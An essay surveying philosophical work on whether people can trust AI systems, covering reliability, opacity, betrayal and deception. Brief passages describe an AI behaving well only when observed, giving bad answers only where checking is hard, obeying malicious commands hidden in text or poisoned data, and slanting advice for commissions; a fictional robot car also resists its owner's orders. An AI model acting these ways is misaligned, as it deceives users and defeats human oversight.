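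Scrutiny can also expose a result that is statistically right but dangerous to act on. One model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a low risk of complications. Doctors expected the prediction to assume the same care for everyone, but the patients in the data had received different care depending on their condition. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of the prediction might have removed the care that kept their risk low.

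Durán admits that he has no general rule for weighing the indicators when they conflict, and that the indicators may change over time. People can therefore use his theory to decide where to look for evidence, but not always to decide how much is enough. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies the theory to teams of people and AI, and treats a team's ability to outperform its members as one more reliability indicator. It describes reliability as a "defeasible" reason to use an output, meaning one that new evidence can overturn.

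General-purpose chatbots meet these standards unevenly. Researchers give them many technical tests and criticize them in public, but results in one subject are weak evidence of reliability in another, and it is unclear which body of science should constrain a system that answers questions on almost any subject. Secrecy is also a bigger problem for the theory than complexity. People can use reliability indicators without following the computation, but someone has to be able to see the indicators, and the company behind a commercial chatbot may keep many of them private.

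### Human experts are opaque too

Science depends on people trusting work they can't repeat themselves. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque AI disrupts this arrangement. Scientists need to trust one another, not merely rely on one another, and they can't trust an AI system in this way. Its users also can't take proper responsibility for its results, because they don't know how it reached them. If researchers use AI to classify a million images, Koskinen wants someone to be able to explain, on request, the criteria behind individual classifications.

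Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human scientists don't meet this standard either. People cannot observe most of their own mental processing, and irrelevant features can influence their classifications without their noticing. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. She justifies the diagnosis by pointing to plaques in a particular region, describing her training on thousands of scans and adding that all her previous classifications have been highly accurate. Other scientists would normally accept this, although none of it reveals what went on in her brain. An AI system with a good explanation tool could in principle offer the same kinds of support. Peters argues that if opacity rules out trust, nobody can trust scientists, which is absurd.

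The comparison shows that trust cannot require a complete account of how a mind or machine works. But people know a lot about how human experts fail. They know that radiologists get tired and that students bluff, and they have centuries of practice in questioning witnesses. A neural network can fail in ways that no human would, so people may learn less about it from the same accuracy figure. This difference should shrink as researchers learn more about how AI systems go wrong.

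Peters says that for scientists to trust the developers of an opaque model, the model must be not only accurate but also validated by AI experts. The developers should design it with scientists in the relevant field and keep monitoring and controlling it. They must also provide explanations that are understandable, plausible and sufficiently faithful.

Peters lists several ways to test explanations. If an explanation tool reports that a lending model relied heavily on applicants' postcodes, developers can change the postcodes and see whether the decisions change, or compare the results of several explanation tools. He accepts that none of these methods is foolproof, but thinks that together they can give real confidence. They also partly answer the regress that Durán and Pozzi describe, because developers can stop adding explanations of explanations once they have tested one against the model's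 behaviour. But their confidence in the explanation then rests on its track record, so even people who insist on explanations end up depending on the kind of evidence that Baron recommends.

Peters's examples are mostly classifiers, which sort things into categories. Testing whether a postcode affected a loan decision is easier than finding out why a chatbot gave a page of advice about a divorce. Few chatbot users have a team of scientists and developers to check explanations for them. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, also denies that dependence on AI in science poses any new problem for the theory of how people gain knowledge from one another. Even if that is right about laboratories, it may do little to reassure someone using a chatbot at home.

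### Reliable but unsafe

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that people should not trust generative AI as a source of information, even though he accepts that it is generally reliable, meaning that its answers are very probably accurate. He thinks trust requires safety. In the philosophical sense he uses, an outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur.

Pritchard asks readers to imagine a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw, so that it nearly fails on every jump. It is reliable but unsafe, and he thinks no sensible person would trust it. Beliefs can have the same defect. Someone who concludes that their lottery ticket has lost, purely because the odds were long, is almost certainly right. But according to Pritchard they don't know it, because they would have been wrong if a few coloured balls had fallen differently. Someone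 who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because such newspapers take great care to print the right numbers.

Safety is therefore different from a very high probability of being right. Suppose one ticket in ten million wins, and a newspaper misprints the winning number once in 100,000 draws. Someone who reads the number there is a hundred times more likely to be wrong than someone who concludes from the odds alone that their ticket lost. Yet on Pritchard's view, only the reader can have knowledge.

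Pritchard considers generative AI unsafe because it hallucinates. When a user objects to a hallucination, the system usually withdraws it at once, and he takes this as a sign that the system was neither confused nor lying but indifferent to truth, a condition that the scholar Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". Pritchard also mentions image systems that describe one picture correctly and fail on another that looks identical to a human. A system like this normally gives true answers because training has made them its default, but in his view it could easily have given false ones. (He argues separately that generative AI cannot believe what it says, and so cannot deserve the kind of trust people place in a human informant.)

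A natural objection is that this argument would also count against trusting people, since they make mistakes too. Pritchard replies that an honest expert who errs was at least trying to tell the truth. But he defines safety by how easily an outcome could have failed, not by anyone's motives. An exhausted doctor could easily misread a scan despite trying hard to get it right, while a good thermometer is safe to rely on even though it isn't trying to tell the truth. Indifference to truth may help explain why a chatbot produces falsehoods, but it doesn't by itself show that a given answer could easily have been false.

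Pritchard's conclusion also depends on how broadly one describes the source. He judges newspapers by how respected ones print lottery results, which they do with exceptional care, but he judges generative AI by its output as a whole. A chatbot might name the capital of Australia correctly a thousand times, however users phrase the question, yet give a different birthday for an obscure poet each time. Only the first answer looks safe. Philosophers call this the generality problem, the difficulty of deciding which process to assess. It affects computational reliabilism too, since a system's reliability depends on which questions one includes.

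Pritchard could answer that users often can't tell which kind of question they have asked. Someone who believes whatever the chatbot says uses the same method for the capital and the birthday, and that method could easily give them a false belief. This is a good argument against indiscriminate trust, but a weaker one against trusting a chatbot only on subjects where it has proved stable and accurate.

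### When people check the output

Pritchard argues that people cannot gain knowledge by *trusting* generative AI, when its output is their only basis for a belief. But he concedes that they can gain knowledge by *using* it, if they stay alert to hallucinations and have independent support for its output. A programmer who runs generated code against good tests, or a student who checks a solution to an equation by substituting it back, may have a belief that could not easily have been false.

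His parachute example helps to explain why. He notes that parachutists carry a reserve in case the main parachute fails. If each fails once in 100 jumps and the failures are independent, both will fail only once in 10,000. (The reserve therefore improves reliability as well as safety, so this part of the example doesn't show that safety matters separately.) A model combined with an independent check is like a parachutist with a reserve. If a company builds a good check into its product, perhaps people could trust the product as a whole, although they should not trust the model alone.

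However, the check must be able to catch the model's mistakes. Asking the same chatbot whether its source is genuine is a weak check because it relies on the system being checked.

Checking answers also takes time. A reader can confirm a quotation in a minute, but checking a summary of forty documents may mean reading all forty. If users had to check every answer, generative AI would be useful mainly for tasks where checking is much easier than doing the work. To save effort on other tasks, they need some way to decide which answers to check.

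### What an explanation adds to a track record

Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions about medicines and get 990 right. Assistant A's ten mistakes are all among the 20 questions about children's doses. Assistant B's ten mistakes are scattered, with nothing to distinguish them from its correct answers. The table shows how many errors a user would catch by checking some of the answers, assuming a check always reveals a mistake.

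| Assistant | Answers the user checks | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The 20 about children's doses | 10 | 0 |
| B | 20 at random | 0.2 on average | 9.8 on average |
| B | 59 at random | 0.6 on average | 9.4 on average |
| B, with informative explanations | 59 whose explanations look doubtful | 9 | 1 |

A and B are equally accurate, but A is far more useful to a careful person. A user who checks 20 of B's answers at random has about an 82% chance of finding no mistakes, and might wrongly conclude that there are none.

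Sorting A's mistakes by subject was enough to reveal its weakness, without anyone looking inside it. This supports Baron's view that people can learn a great deal from outputs. But an explanation of the mistakes could show how far the weakness extends. If A makes them because it ignores body weight, its users should also worry about very light adults, even if the test included none. They would not have that reason to worry if A had instead learned from a faulty table of children's doses. The track record is the same in both cases, so users need an explanation to know which one applies.

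An explanation also helps when the questions change. A's 99% accuracy depends on how rarely the test asked about children. If half of a clinic's 1,000 questions concerned children's doses, and A still got half of those wrong, it would make about 250 mistakes and its accuracy would fall to 75%. A made no mistakes on the other 980 test questions, but if those were a random sample, its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

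For Assistant B, explanations would have to separate individual wrong answers from right ones, which is harder. In the last row of the table, nine of the ten wrong answers have explanations that look doubtful, perhaps because they cite a withdrawn guideline, and so do 50 right answers. The user checks these 59 answers and misses only one error. If the explanations looked equally convincing for right and wrong answers, they would not help the user find errors, and they might lead the user to stop checking.

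Sometimes a user doesn't need to know how the system reached its answer, because the reasons given with the answer are enough to justify it. *Justifiability and AI* draws on the distinction between motivating reasons, which actually lead someone to a decision, and normative reasons, which count in its favour. If a chatbot supplies a valid proof, a mathematician can accept the theorem whatever happened inside the model. Likewise, a user can accept a drug dose after checking that it matches a current official guideline.

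Explanations may also matter for reasons other than accuracy. An official who must defend a decision to the person it affects, for example, can use an explanation even if the system is never wrong. Cheon (2025) treats making AI explicable as a duty that other considerations can outweigh, and connects it to both warranted trust and the autonomy of people who make decisions with AI. Buijsman (2026) also argues for requiring explanations in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*.

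### Why chatbots are hard to judge

Most people who ask a chatbot a question have neither a table of its errors nor a tested explanation, so they have to judge the answer itself, much as they would judge a stranger's claim online. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), argues that the strategies people normally use to judge such claims don't readily work with chatbots.

One strategy is to consider the authority of the source. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot have authority because it models what people write but has no independent connection to the world they write about. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on records of the board game Othello and found good evidence that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a general chatbot would have learned about the game amid everything else people have written, including commentary on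 Shakespeare's *Othello*, and that this could mislead it.

That argument seems too quick if it is meant to rule out every kind of authority. A railway timetable has no concern for the truth either, yet passengers reasonably treat it as authoritative because of how the railway produces it and how reliable it has been. A chatbot might come to deserve similar authority on particular subjects, but it sounds just as authoritative on subjects where it doesn't deserve it.

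Another strategy is to judge by style. A person who writes about particle physics the way physicists do has probably spent years learning the subject, so the style is some evidence of knowledge. A language model learns the style directly from text and can use it just as fluently in a false answer as in a true one.

Magnus also thinks a track record is harder to use than it may seem. Results for one chatbot don't carry over to another, and a company may alter its chatbot between conversations. If a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or engineers may have corrected only that answer. Its accuracy can also depend on the topic and on how the user phrases the question. He therefore rejects the unquestioning attitude that Baron considers suitable for AI, and says people should believe a chatbot only on the basis of reflection. His point about changing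 versions is strong, but testers can partly address it by repeating their tests after each update and varying the wording of the questions.

The experience of using a chatbot can make reflection less likely. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue that the combination of opacity and smoothness makes it hard for users to match their trust to how trustworthy the system is. Users can't see a chatbot's training data or follow its algorithm, yet the conversation flows so smoothly that they may hardly notice the technology. The chatbot calls itself "I", and a pause before it answers can feel like thought.

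They give a small example from March 2023, when one of them asked both Google Search and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*. Google's featured answer was 1503, and ChatGPT's was 1802. Current chatbots are much less likely to make that mistake, but a reader who didn't already know roughly when Leonardo lived couldn't have told from the form of an answer like "1802" that it was wrong. A search engine also lists the pages it found, so a reader can compare them and see who wrote them. Chatbots that link to their sources restore some of these cues, if readers open the links and check that the pages support the answer.

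## Can an AI system betray someone?

Users can protect themselves against many mistakes by checking an AI system's answers, but a mistake is different from a betrayal. Many philosophers think trust differs from reliance because trust can be betrayed. This creates a dilemma for anyone who speaks of trusting AI. If an AI system cannot betray its users, it seems they can only rely on it, as they rely on a lift. If it can betray them, trusting it exposes them to a danger that ordinary tools don't pose, because tools have no aims that could conflict with those of their users.

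Each half of the dilemma rests on an assumption that may be false. The first half requires every breach of trust to be a betrayal, but an author who misses a deadline may let an editor down without betraying anyone. The second requires the system itself to do the betraying, but a company could also betray its customers through a system with no aims of its own.

### Disappointment without betrayal

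In 2019, a group of experts advising the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The guidelines call for trust in the technology itself as well as in the people and organisations around it. *In AI We Trust*, by the philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), argues that the technology is not the kind of thing anyone can trust.

Ryan collects five conditions for trust from the philosophical literature. Someone who trusts a friend to keep a secret is confident that the friend will keep it, believes the friend is able to, and is vulnerable if the friend talks. They may feel betrayed if the friend talks, and they have some view of the friend's motives. Philosophers disagree about whether motives matter and which ones trust requires. On the rational account, motives don't matter, because trusting is just predicting what someone will do. On the affective account, the friend must act out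 of goodwill, and on the normative account, out of a commitment to do what they ought to do.

AI can meet the first three conditions. Passengers can be confident in a competent self-driving car, and they are vulnerable to it. But Ryan argues that AI fails the affective account because nothing matters to it. A machine programmed to imitate an emotional reaction still won't care that someone is counting on it. AI also fails the normative account because it cannot understand its relationship with the user or bear responsibility for a breach. A responsible friend can also decide that it is right to break a promise to keep a secret, for example if the secret is that someone has locked a politician in a basement.

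That leaves the rational account, which AI satisfies. Ryan replies that this account describes reliance rather than trust. He borrows an example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his good behaviour but don't trust him, so he could disappoint them but not betray them. Ryan also cites Onora O'Neill's point that people sometimes trust those with a bad record, as when former enemies sign a peace treaty. This suggests that trust is more than a prediction from past performance. A defender of the rational account could answer that the signatories are still making a prediction, based on what each side now stands to lose.

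Ryan illustrates the difference between disappointment and betrayal with a story from Herman Tavani. Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. His wife needs to get to hospital, and he tells Johnny to drive through a red light. Johnny refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and resists when Tavani tries to take control. Tavani would feel let down, but he admits it would be unfair to accuse Johnny of betrayal, since its software left it no freedom to do anything else.

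This reasoning fits a robot with fixed rules better than it fits a chatbot. Nobody wrote the rules that a language model follows, and it may answer the same request differently the next time. But picking at random among likely words is not the freedom Tavani has in mind, and it gives a user no more reason to blame the software. Ryan's conclusion may therefore still hold, but his claim that AI systems act on criteria set by their designers needs updating. Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, similarly concludes that doctors can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

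### Must an informant believe what it says?

Pritchard argues that generative AI is too unsafe a source to trust. He also denies that it could deserve the trust people place in a human informant. He proposes as a minimal condition that trustworthy informants present information they believe to be true. Liars fail this condition even if they tell the truth by accident.

Pritchard supports the condition with a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. A creationist teaches evolution at a school. She teaches it very well because that is her job, but she believes none of it and keeps this to herself. Her pupils can and should rely on her lessons, which match what the experts accept. But Pritchard expects that a pupil who had a religious upbringing and gave up creationism because of those lessons would feel betrayed on discovering that the teacher never believed them. He concludes that the teacher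 was not trustworthy.

He thinks generative AI is not a candidate for this kind of trust. He says it has learned to mimic human reasoning from a vast number of examples but does not understand the language it produces, so it can neither believe nor disbelieve what it says. In this respect he compares it to a thermometer rather than a liar. Users who trust it as they would a person are making the mistake known as the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot that people credited with understanding.

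The teacher's case supports the condition better than the conclusion about AI. The pupil feels betrayed because the teacher hid a contrary belief. If a chatbot has no beliefs, it can't do that. The case also shows that an informant can fail the condition and still be an excellent source. This is closer to how Lackey used the case, which was to argue that pupils can gain knowledge from a teacher who doesn't believe what she teaches.

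Pritchard acknowledges that not everyone accepts that language models lack understanding, and cites Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer's survey of the debate. He grants that outputs alone won't always show whether a system is thinking or mimicking, so he relies on how the systems produce them. But we can know that a network learned from human text without knowing what it learned. The network trained on Othello games, for example, seems to represent the board internally. Representing a board is not the same as believing something about it, and philosophers disagree about what more a belief requires.

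If the dissenters are right, users have a new reason to trust AI systems but also a new reason to worry, because a system that can believe what it says could also lie. Pritchard leaves open whether some future kind of AI could meet his condition, but he doubts that agents will, because developers build them on generative AI.

### Accounts that allow trust in AI

Philosophers who defend trust in AI need an account that distinguishes trust from reliance without crediting machines with human feelings. One approach is to attribute a weaker kind of agency to AI. In *Intentional Machines*, Starke and colleagues (2022) defend trust in medical AI against the charges that it is conceptually confused and that it is dangerous. As Durán and Pozzi explain, Starke and colleagues attribute agency to AI because of its role in a network of people and things, without supposing that it has beliefs or desires.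 They compare it to the Berlin key, which acts in a thin sense because it makes residents lock the door before they can remove it from the lock.

On this view, people can trust an AI system's intentions as well as its reliability and competence, and they have less reason to trust its intentions if it has discriminatory effects. A system would presumably betray its users if it pursued an aim they had good reason to think it didn't have. Intentions thus separate trust from reliance, but only weakly. The Berlin key has intentions in the same minimal sense, so a resident who relies on the key would seem to trust it too. Durán and Pozzi also doubt that such minimal agency can support the normative expectations that trust involves, since it is unclear whether a minimal agent could be responsible for anything.

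Durán and Pozzi describe two similar accounts. Chen holds that AI has "derived intentionality" because people made it for their own purposes, and asks whether it is disposed to prove reliable when others trust it. In practice, this means that engineers should make AI reliable and robust, a requirement that also applies to bridges. But the idea points to a real difference between AI and simple tools. A system that behaved well under observation and worse once people stopped checking would fail in a way that a climber's rope can't, and researchers now test models for this kind of behaviour. Lewis and Marsh go further, arguing that denying AI any agency is unjustified human exceptionalism. For them, whether a system can betray someone depends on its purpose and on the possibility of deception, so users need to know its goals.

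In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) bases his account on discretion instead of agency. A hospital doctor might let an AI system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. The doctor gives it authority over that question and expects both that it will do the job well and that it should, because that is what it is for. This expectation separates trust from reliance. If the system fails, moral blame falls on the people who designed it, so any betrayal would be theirs.

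It is less clear whom or what the doctor trusts. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, reads Nickel as saying that the doctor trusts the system itself. But Nickel also sketches a view on which the designers exercise the discretion through the system, in order to avoid claiming that anyone trusts the system. On this view, Nickel doesn't have to explain how software could deserve trust, but disagrees little with Ryan, who never denied that people can trust developers.

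Ferrario, Loi and Viganò's account of trust leaves out moral expectations. As Durán and Pozzi describe it, a doctor who starts using a diagnostic system at first only relies on it, and keeps forming new beliefs about how well it works. After enough good results, the doctor stops monitoring the system and now has "simple trust" in it. A fuller kind of trust adds the belief that the system is trustworthy. If the system fails a doctor who has simple trust in it, the doctor is not betrayed but has a reason to start monitoring it again.

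Durán and Pozzi object that people often rely on things without monitoring them. Most passengers rely on a lift without looking up its safety record, and their inattention doesn't seem to turn that reliance into trust. Monitoring doesn't always rule out trust either. Viehoff cites cases described by Gordon in which people seem to trust someone while checking that the person does what they should.

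### Betrayal by ropes, hands and memories

Like Ferrario and colleagues, Nguyen thinks that a person who trusts something has stopped questioning it, but he gives betrayal an important role. He points out that people readily say they were betrayed by the ground in an earthquake, by their shaking hands or by their failing memory. He quotes a manual that warns trail runners not to trust wooden bridges and stiles. A runner may have no other way across, so the advice is to rely on the bridge but stay suspicious of it.

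Nguyen explains these ways of speaking by arguing that people use trust to make things part of their own agency. Someone who trusts an online calendar acts on its entries much as they would act on their own memory. If the calendar is wrong, they feel betrayed because something that worked as part of them has failed. Nguyen is looking for what this experience has in common with betrayal by a friend. He does not claim that the two are exactly alike, or that a calendar deserves moral criticism.

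This account distinguishes trust from reliance and describes something that happens to heavy users of AI. A programmer who has accepted a coding assistant's suggestions for a year may feel a bad one as a lapse in their own work. But the account makes betrayal depend on the user's attitude and leaves largely open whether the system did anything wrong. On this account, a calendar that fails because of a software bug and one that hides a competitor's event would both betray an unquestioning user, even though the difference between them is, for some purposes, the most important fact about the case.

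Viehoff tries to defend accounts like Nguyen's by rethinking betrayal. He notes that even breaches of trust between people often fall short of it. If a student misses an appointment that a lecturer trusted them to keep, the lecturer may feel slightly annoyed, but "betrayal" would be far too strong a word. A violinist whose bow breaks during a concert, however, feels more than disappointment. Viehoff suggests that these failures of trust all involve surprise, the sudden reversal of a reasonable expectation, and machines can surprise people as easily as friends can.

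In the betrayal-aversion experiment by Aimone and colleagues, many students were warier of a person than of a lottery with the same odds. A bad outcome should have been equally surprising from either, which gives a reason to doubt that betrayal is only a matter of surprise. For at least some people, it matters that somebody chose to let them down.

### Is the word worth keeping?

Another defence starts from how people want to use the word "trustworthy". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, summarise the sceptical argument that only something with motives, goodwill or moral obligations can be trustworthy, and that AI has none of these, so trustworthy AI is a contradiction. Thomas Metzinger, who belonged to the European Commission's expert group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti and colleagues reply that trust in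 people and trust in AI are separate notions with a common core. Both require reliability and something more, and both matter because the truster is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome.

With people, the additional element may be a moral obligation, such as a friend's duty not to let go of a ladder on purpose. With AI, Zanotti and colleagues look for properties such as fairness, transparency and respect for users' autonomy. They note that some programs that detect skin cancer from images match or outperform doctors in tests but do significantly worse on dark skin. On their view, a system could score well overall and still not be trustworthy. By analogy with betrayal, a system would breach trust if it violated the values it was supposed to respect.

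Their account distinguishes trust from reliance, but the example is not ideal, because a program that often misses cancer in patients with dark skin is merely unreliable for them. Human oversight is a better example, since a hospital could wrong its patients by leaving even a very accurate program unsupervised. A sceptic could accept all of these requirements but call them "responsible AI". Zanotti and colleagues themselves mention that talk of trustworthy AI could be treated as a metaphor, which would let regulators use the phrase without claiming that machines have obligations.

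Viehoff asks which concept of trust people would do best to adopt. He argues that either a narrow concept limited to agents or a wide one that includes machines would do, as long as everyone understood which one they were using. Both pick out something worth knowing about. Once Kant's neighbours stopped wondering whether he would appear on time, they trusted him according to the wide concept but merely relied on him according to the narrow one.

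People may use the wide concept while keeping the associations of the narrow one, so that calling software "trustworthy" suggests it cares about them. Critics such as Ryan fear that this will deceive users and help companies avoid responsibility. Viehoff doubts that the confusion is common and cites evidence that people willing to judge AI's trustworthiness are no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. He also thinks the critics overlook a benefit of the wide concept. If AI is not the kind of thing anyone can trust, nobody can distrust it either, and users can only decline to rely on it. He wants people to be able to feel anger and resentment towards technology that powerful companies more or less force on them, partly because open distrust may push designers to do better.

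But people who accept the narrow concept can still distrust the company, which may be more effective than getting angry at its chatbot. Viehoff's argument is stronger for users who don't know which company is responsible or who must use its product. He accepts that the effects of either concept are hard to predict.

### Who would be the betrayer?

A chatbot's users may be betrayed even if the chatbot itself cannot betray anyone. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues this in *AI and Trust* (2025) without attributing agency to AI. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which people place in a friend because of who the friend is, from social trust, which they place in strangers and services because laws and technology make them predictable. For example, someone who wants a parcel taken across town can ask a friend or pay the post office. Schneier thinks that people often confuse the two kinds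 when they deal with companies, and that companies profit from being mistaken for friends.

Schneier calls many internet services "double agents", because they appear to work for their users while secretly working for their owners. He expects AI to be worse because a chatbot talks like a person, may know its user intimately, and may be impossible to avoid. If it recommends a hotel, the user can't tell whether the hotel is the best deal or has paid the AI company a commission. If it explains a political issue, it might favour a party that has given the company money. Schneier presents these as possibilities. His argument shows that companies have a motive and an opportunity to slant advice, but not how often they do it.

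The double agent might also serve someone other than its owner. Schneier warns that criminals and governments will try to manipulate AI systems, for example by tampering with training data or hiding malicious commands in text that a model reads. If an attacker makes a company's assistant recommend a fraudulent investment, the attacker has deceived the user but hasn't betrayed them, because the user never trusted the attacker. The company may have let the user down by failing to protect the system, but it didn't intend the harm.

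It can be hard to prove that anyone intended to deceive. Judith Simon, in the Blog of the APA's *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025), therefore uses a definition of deception that doesn't require intent. She describes four ways in which generative AI deceives people:

- Users may think they are talking to a person. A client might confide in a psychotherapist who is in fact a program.
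- Users may know that they are talking to a machine but wrongly believe that it understands them or feels for them.
- The content may mislead people, as fake videos and scientific papers with invented references do.
- Users may mistake what the software is for. A search engine finds existing text, while a language model writes new text, so a person searching their email with generative AI might "find" a message that nobody ever sent.

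These deceptions involve different people. A fake video usually has a human author who set out to fool viewers, but the viewers may have had no relationship with that person to betray. A company more plausibly betrays someone when it presents a program as a therapist or a text generator as a search engine, because it has invited people to depend on the product for that purpose. A lonely user, however, may attribute feelings to a chatbot even though its maker has warned them not to. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) discusses how users take part in their own deception. It borrows Simone Natale's term "banal deception" for influence that is hard to notice because companies build it into default settings, suggestions and ordinary conversation.

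Simon defends her broad definition by comparing deception with discrimination. A hiring rule can unfairly exclude a group even if the employer didn't mean it to, and a law that requires proof of intent leaves many victims without a remedy. She likewise wants to hold developers responsible for the false beliefs their products cause, including through negligence. She admits that this blurs the line between deceiving people and letting them make a mistake. Deception in her sense is also not enough for betrayal, because a company that carelessly releases a confusing product deceives its users without necessarily being disloyal to them.

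In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Christian Tarsney also defines deception and manipulation without referring to intentions. Roughly, an AI-generated statement is deceptive if it leads people away from beliefs they would endorse if they had the relevant information and enough time to think, and manipulative if it leads them away from choices they would endorse in those conditions. Tarsney thinks AI should meet stricter standards for both than people normally apply to each other, and suggests systems that add context to AI-generated statements.

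Advice can meet the definition even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a chatbot accurately praises a hotel's pool and breakfast but omits that a better hotel next door costs half as much. If the user would have chosen the other hotel had they known about both, the advice was manipulative in Tarsney's sense, whatever the chatbot or its maker intended. It seems an innocent error could also count as deceptive, so the definition is better for identifying advice that needs correcting than for identifying betrayal. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) adds that deceptive persuasion is itself harmful, even before any bad outcome, because it bypasses a person's ability to decide rationally.

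### Which disagreements matter to users?

A travel assistant might recommend an expensive hotel to a user who has stopped checking its advice, either because the company has told it to favour hotels that pay a commission or because it has used an out-of-date price. The table applies five of the accounts to both versions.

| Account | Hidden commission | Out-of-date price |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan | The company may have betrayed the user; the assistant has only disappointed them | The assistant has disappointed the user |
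| Nickel | The people behind the assistant have failed in an obligation | They are to blame if they were careless |
| Ferrario and colleagues | The user's trust has failed; betrayal plays no part | The same |
| Nguyen | The assistant has betrayed the user, as a faulty memory might | The same |
| Zanotti and colleagues | The assistant was not trustworthy, because it lacked transparency | The assistant was not reliable enough |

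These accounts give the user's attitude very different labels, but on all of them the user can still complain to the company about the commission and compare prices next time. Much of the dispute over whether to call that attitude "trust" is therefore verbal, like the question of whether Pluto is a planet. Astronomers had reasons for changing their definition in 2006, but the change did not affect Pluto's orbit. Schneier wants trustworthy AI and Ryan thinks there can be no such thing, but what Schneier calls social trust is largely reliability and predictability, which Ryan would call reliance. Both deny that AI is a friend and hold the people behind it responsible.

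Viehoff thinks the dispute is about more than words, because the rival concepts of trust lead to contradictory conclusions about cases such as Kant's neighbours. Nguyen, however, describes the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others, and denies that it replaces the kind people place in agents. Even if the concepts are incompatible, users can usually make the same decisions with either.

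Other disagreements should affect what users do. If Schneier is right about commercial pressure, users should be most careful where their interests differ from the company's, as they often do over purchases and subscriptions. Users of a public library's chatbot might have less reason to worry about that pressure, although the chatbot could be just as inaccurate.

It also matters whether a system could have aims of its own and act on them selectively. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong, with the errors spread evenly between answers that are easy to check and those that are hard to check. A user who checks the 100 easiest will find about five errors, which is a fair guide to the rest. If the assistant instead gives bad answers only where checking is difficult, the user will find no errors in those 100 and be falsely reassured. Detecting this behavior requires different tests,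 whether or not it counts as betrayal.

Users also have to decide when to stop monitoring an AI system. Nguyen thinks people with limited time and attention have to take an unquestioning attitude towards many things, so he doesn't treat it as a mistake in itself. But the Prindle Institute's *Thinking about Trust with C. Thi Nguyen*, a podcast interview, warns that unquestioning trust in devices leaves people more vulnerable to large corporations than they realise. The risk grows as users give a system more discretion. Someone can let an agent sort their holiday photographs without supervision and still require it to ask before it spends money.

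Whether a chatbot has beliefs or feelings may matter a great deal to someone who confides in it every evening, though it makes little difference to someone who wants a train time. Simon points out that most forms of psychotherapy depend on the therapist's attitude and relationship to the client, as well as on what the therapist says. She considers it obvious that current AI only simulates empathy, though others find the question harder. If she is right, a person who values a chatbot's company because they think it cares about them is wrong about the thing they value, even if its advice is good and its maker has never tried to exploit them.

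## Who answers for harm?

A chatbot can harm its users even if it can't betray them. According to the argument from harm, users who trust AI then have nobody to answer for the damage. Someone who trusts another person risks a loss but has some protection, because they can demand an explanation or compensation if things go wrong. The other person knows this and so has a reason to take care. Software has no money to pay compensation and no reputation that it minds losing, so someone who trusts it seems to take the risk without the protection.

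Pepijn Al's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains how this protection works between people. Telling a trustworthy friend "I'm counting on you" gives them an extra reason to keep a secret, and blaming a friend who reveals it may change what they do next time. But counting on a car doesn't make it less likely to break down, and blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn won't improve its directions. Koskinen's objection to AI in science rests on a similar point, that trust is possible only between agents who can take responsibility for their actions.

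But engineers can answer for the collapse of a bridge they built, even though the bridge itself can't. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the people behind an AI system cannot or will not answer for what it does. This premise is more plausible for some kinds of harm than for others.

### Bad answers and growing dependence

The simplest case is a wrong output. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, imagine a medical assistant that its developer trained on an online forum where non-experts discuss medical problems. Its advice sounds convincing but is unsafe. An injured patient could point to a specific answer and to the developer's bad choice of training data. Responsibility is harder to assign if the developer chose the data carefully and the system failed in a way nobody expected, or if the patient ignored a warning. Even then,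 there is an event to investigate, and a record of the conversation may show what the patient read.

People who depend on an AI system can be harmed even if it never gives them a wrong answer. Manzini and colleagues note that people form emotional bonds with AI systems even when they know they are talking to a machine, and that users who trust an assistant too much may tell it secrets that a criminal could later obtain. Suppose a company changes the personality of a companion chatbot that a lonely man has talked to every evening for years. He has lost something he had come to need, even though nobody gave him bad advice and the company may have been within its rights.

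It is hard to say who should answer for that. His dependence grew out of thousands of his own small choices and many of the company's design decisions, and the harm may not have begun on any particular date. Some of the possible losses fall on people other than users. Durán and Pozzi report DeCamp and Tilburt's fear that talk of trusting medical AI could erode trust in doctors, who may sometimes be less accurate than the machine. If that happened, no patient could trace the loss to one company's product.

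### Does talk of trust shift the blame?

Some critics think that calling AI trustworthy is itself harmful because it helps companies avoid blame. Ryan (2020) raises this worry. Durán and Pozzi report a sharper version from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who predicts that malicious actors will try to escape liability for their software by blaming its autonomy or consciousness. She sees AI as a set of techniques for developing software, and thinks people should make their institutions more trustworthy instead. The philosopher Jonathan Tallant has described efforts to promote trust in automated cars as a marketing move.

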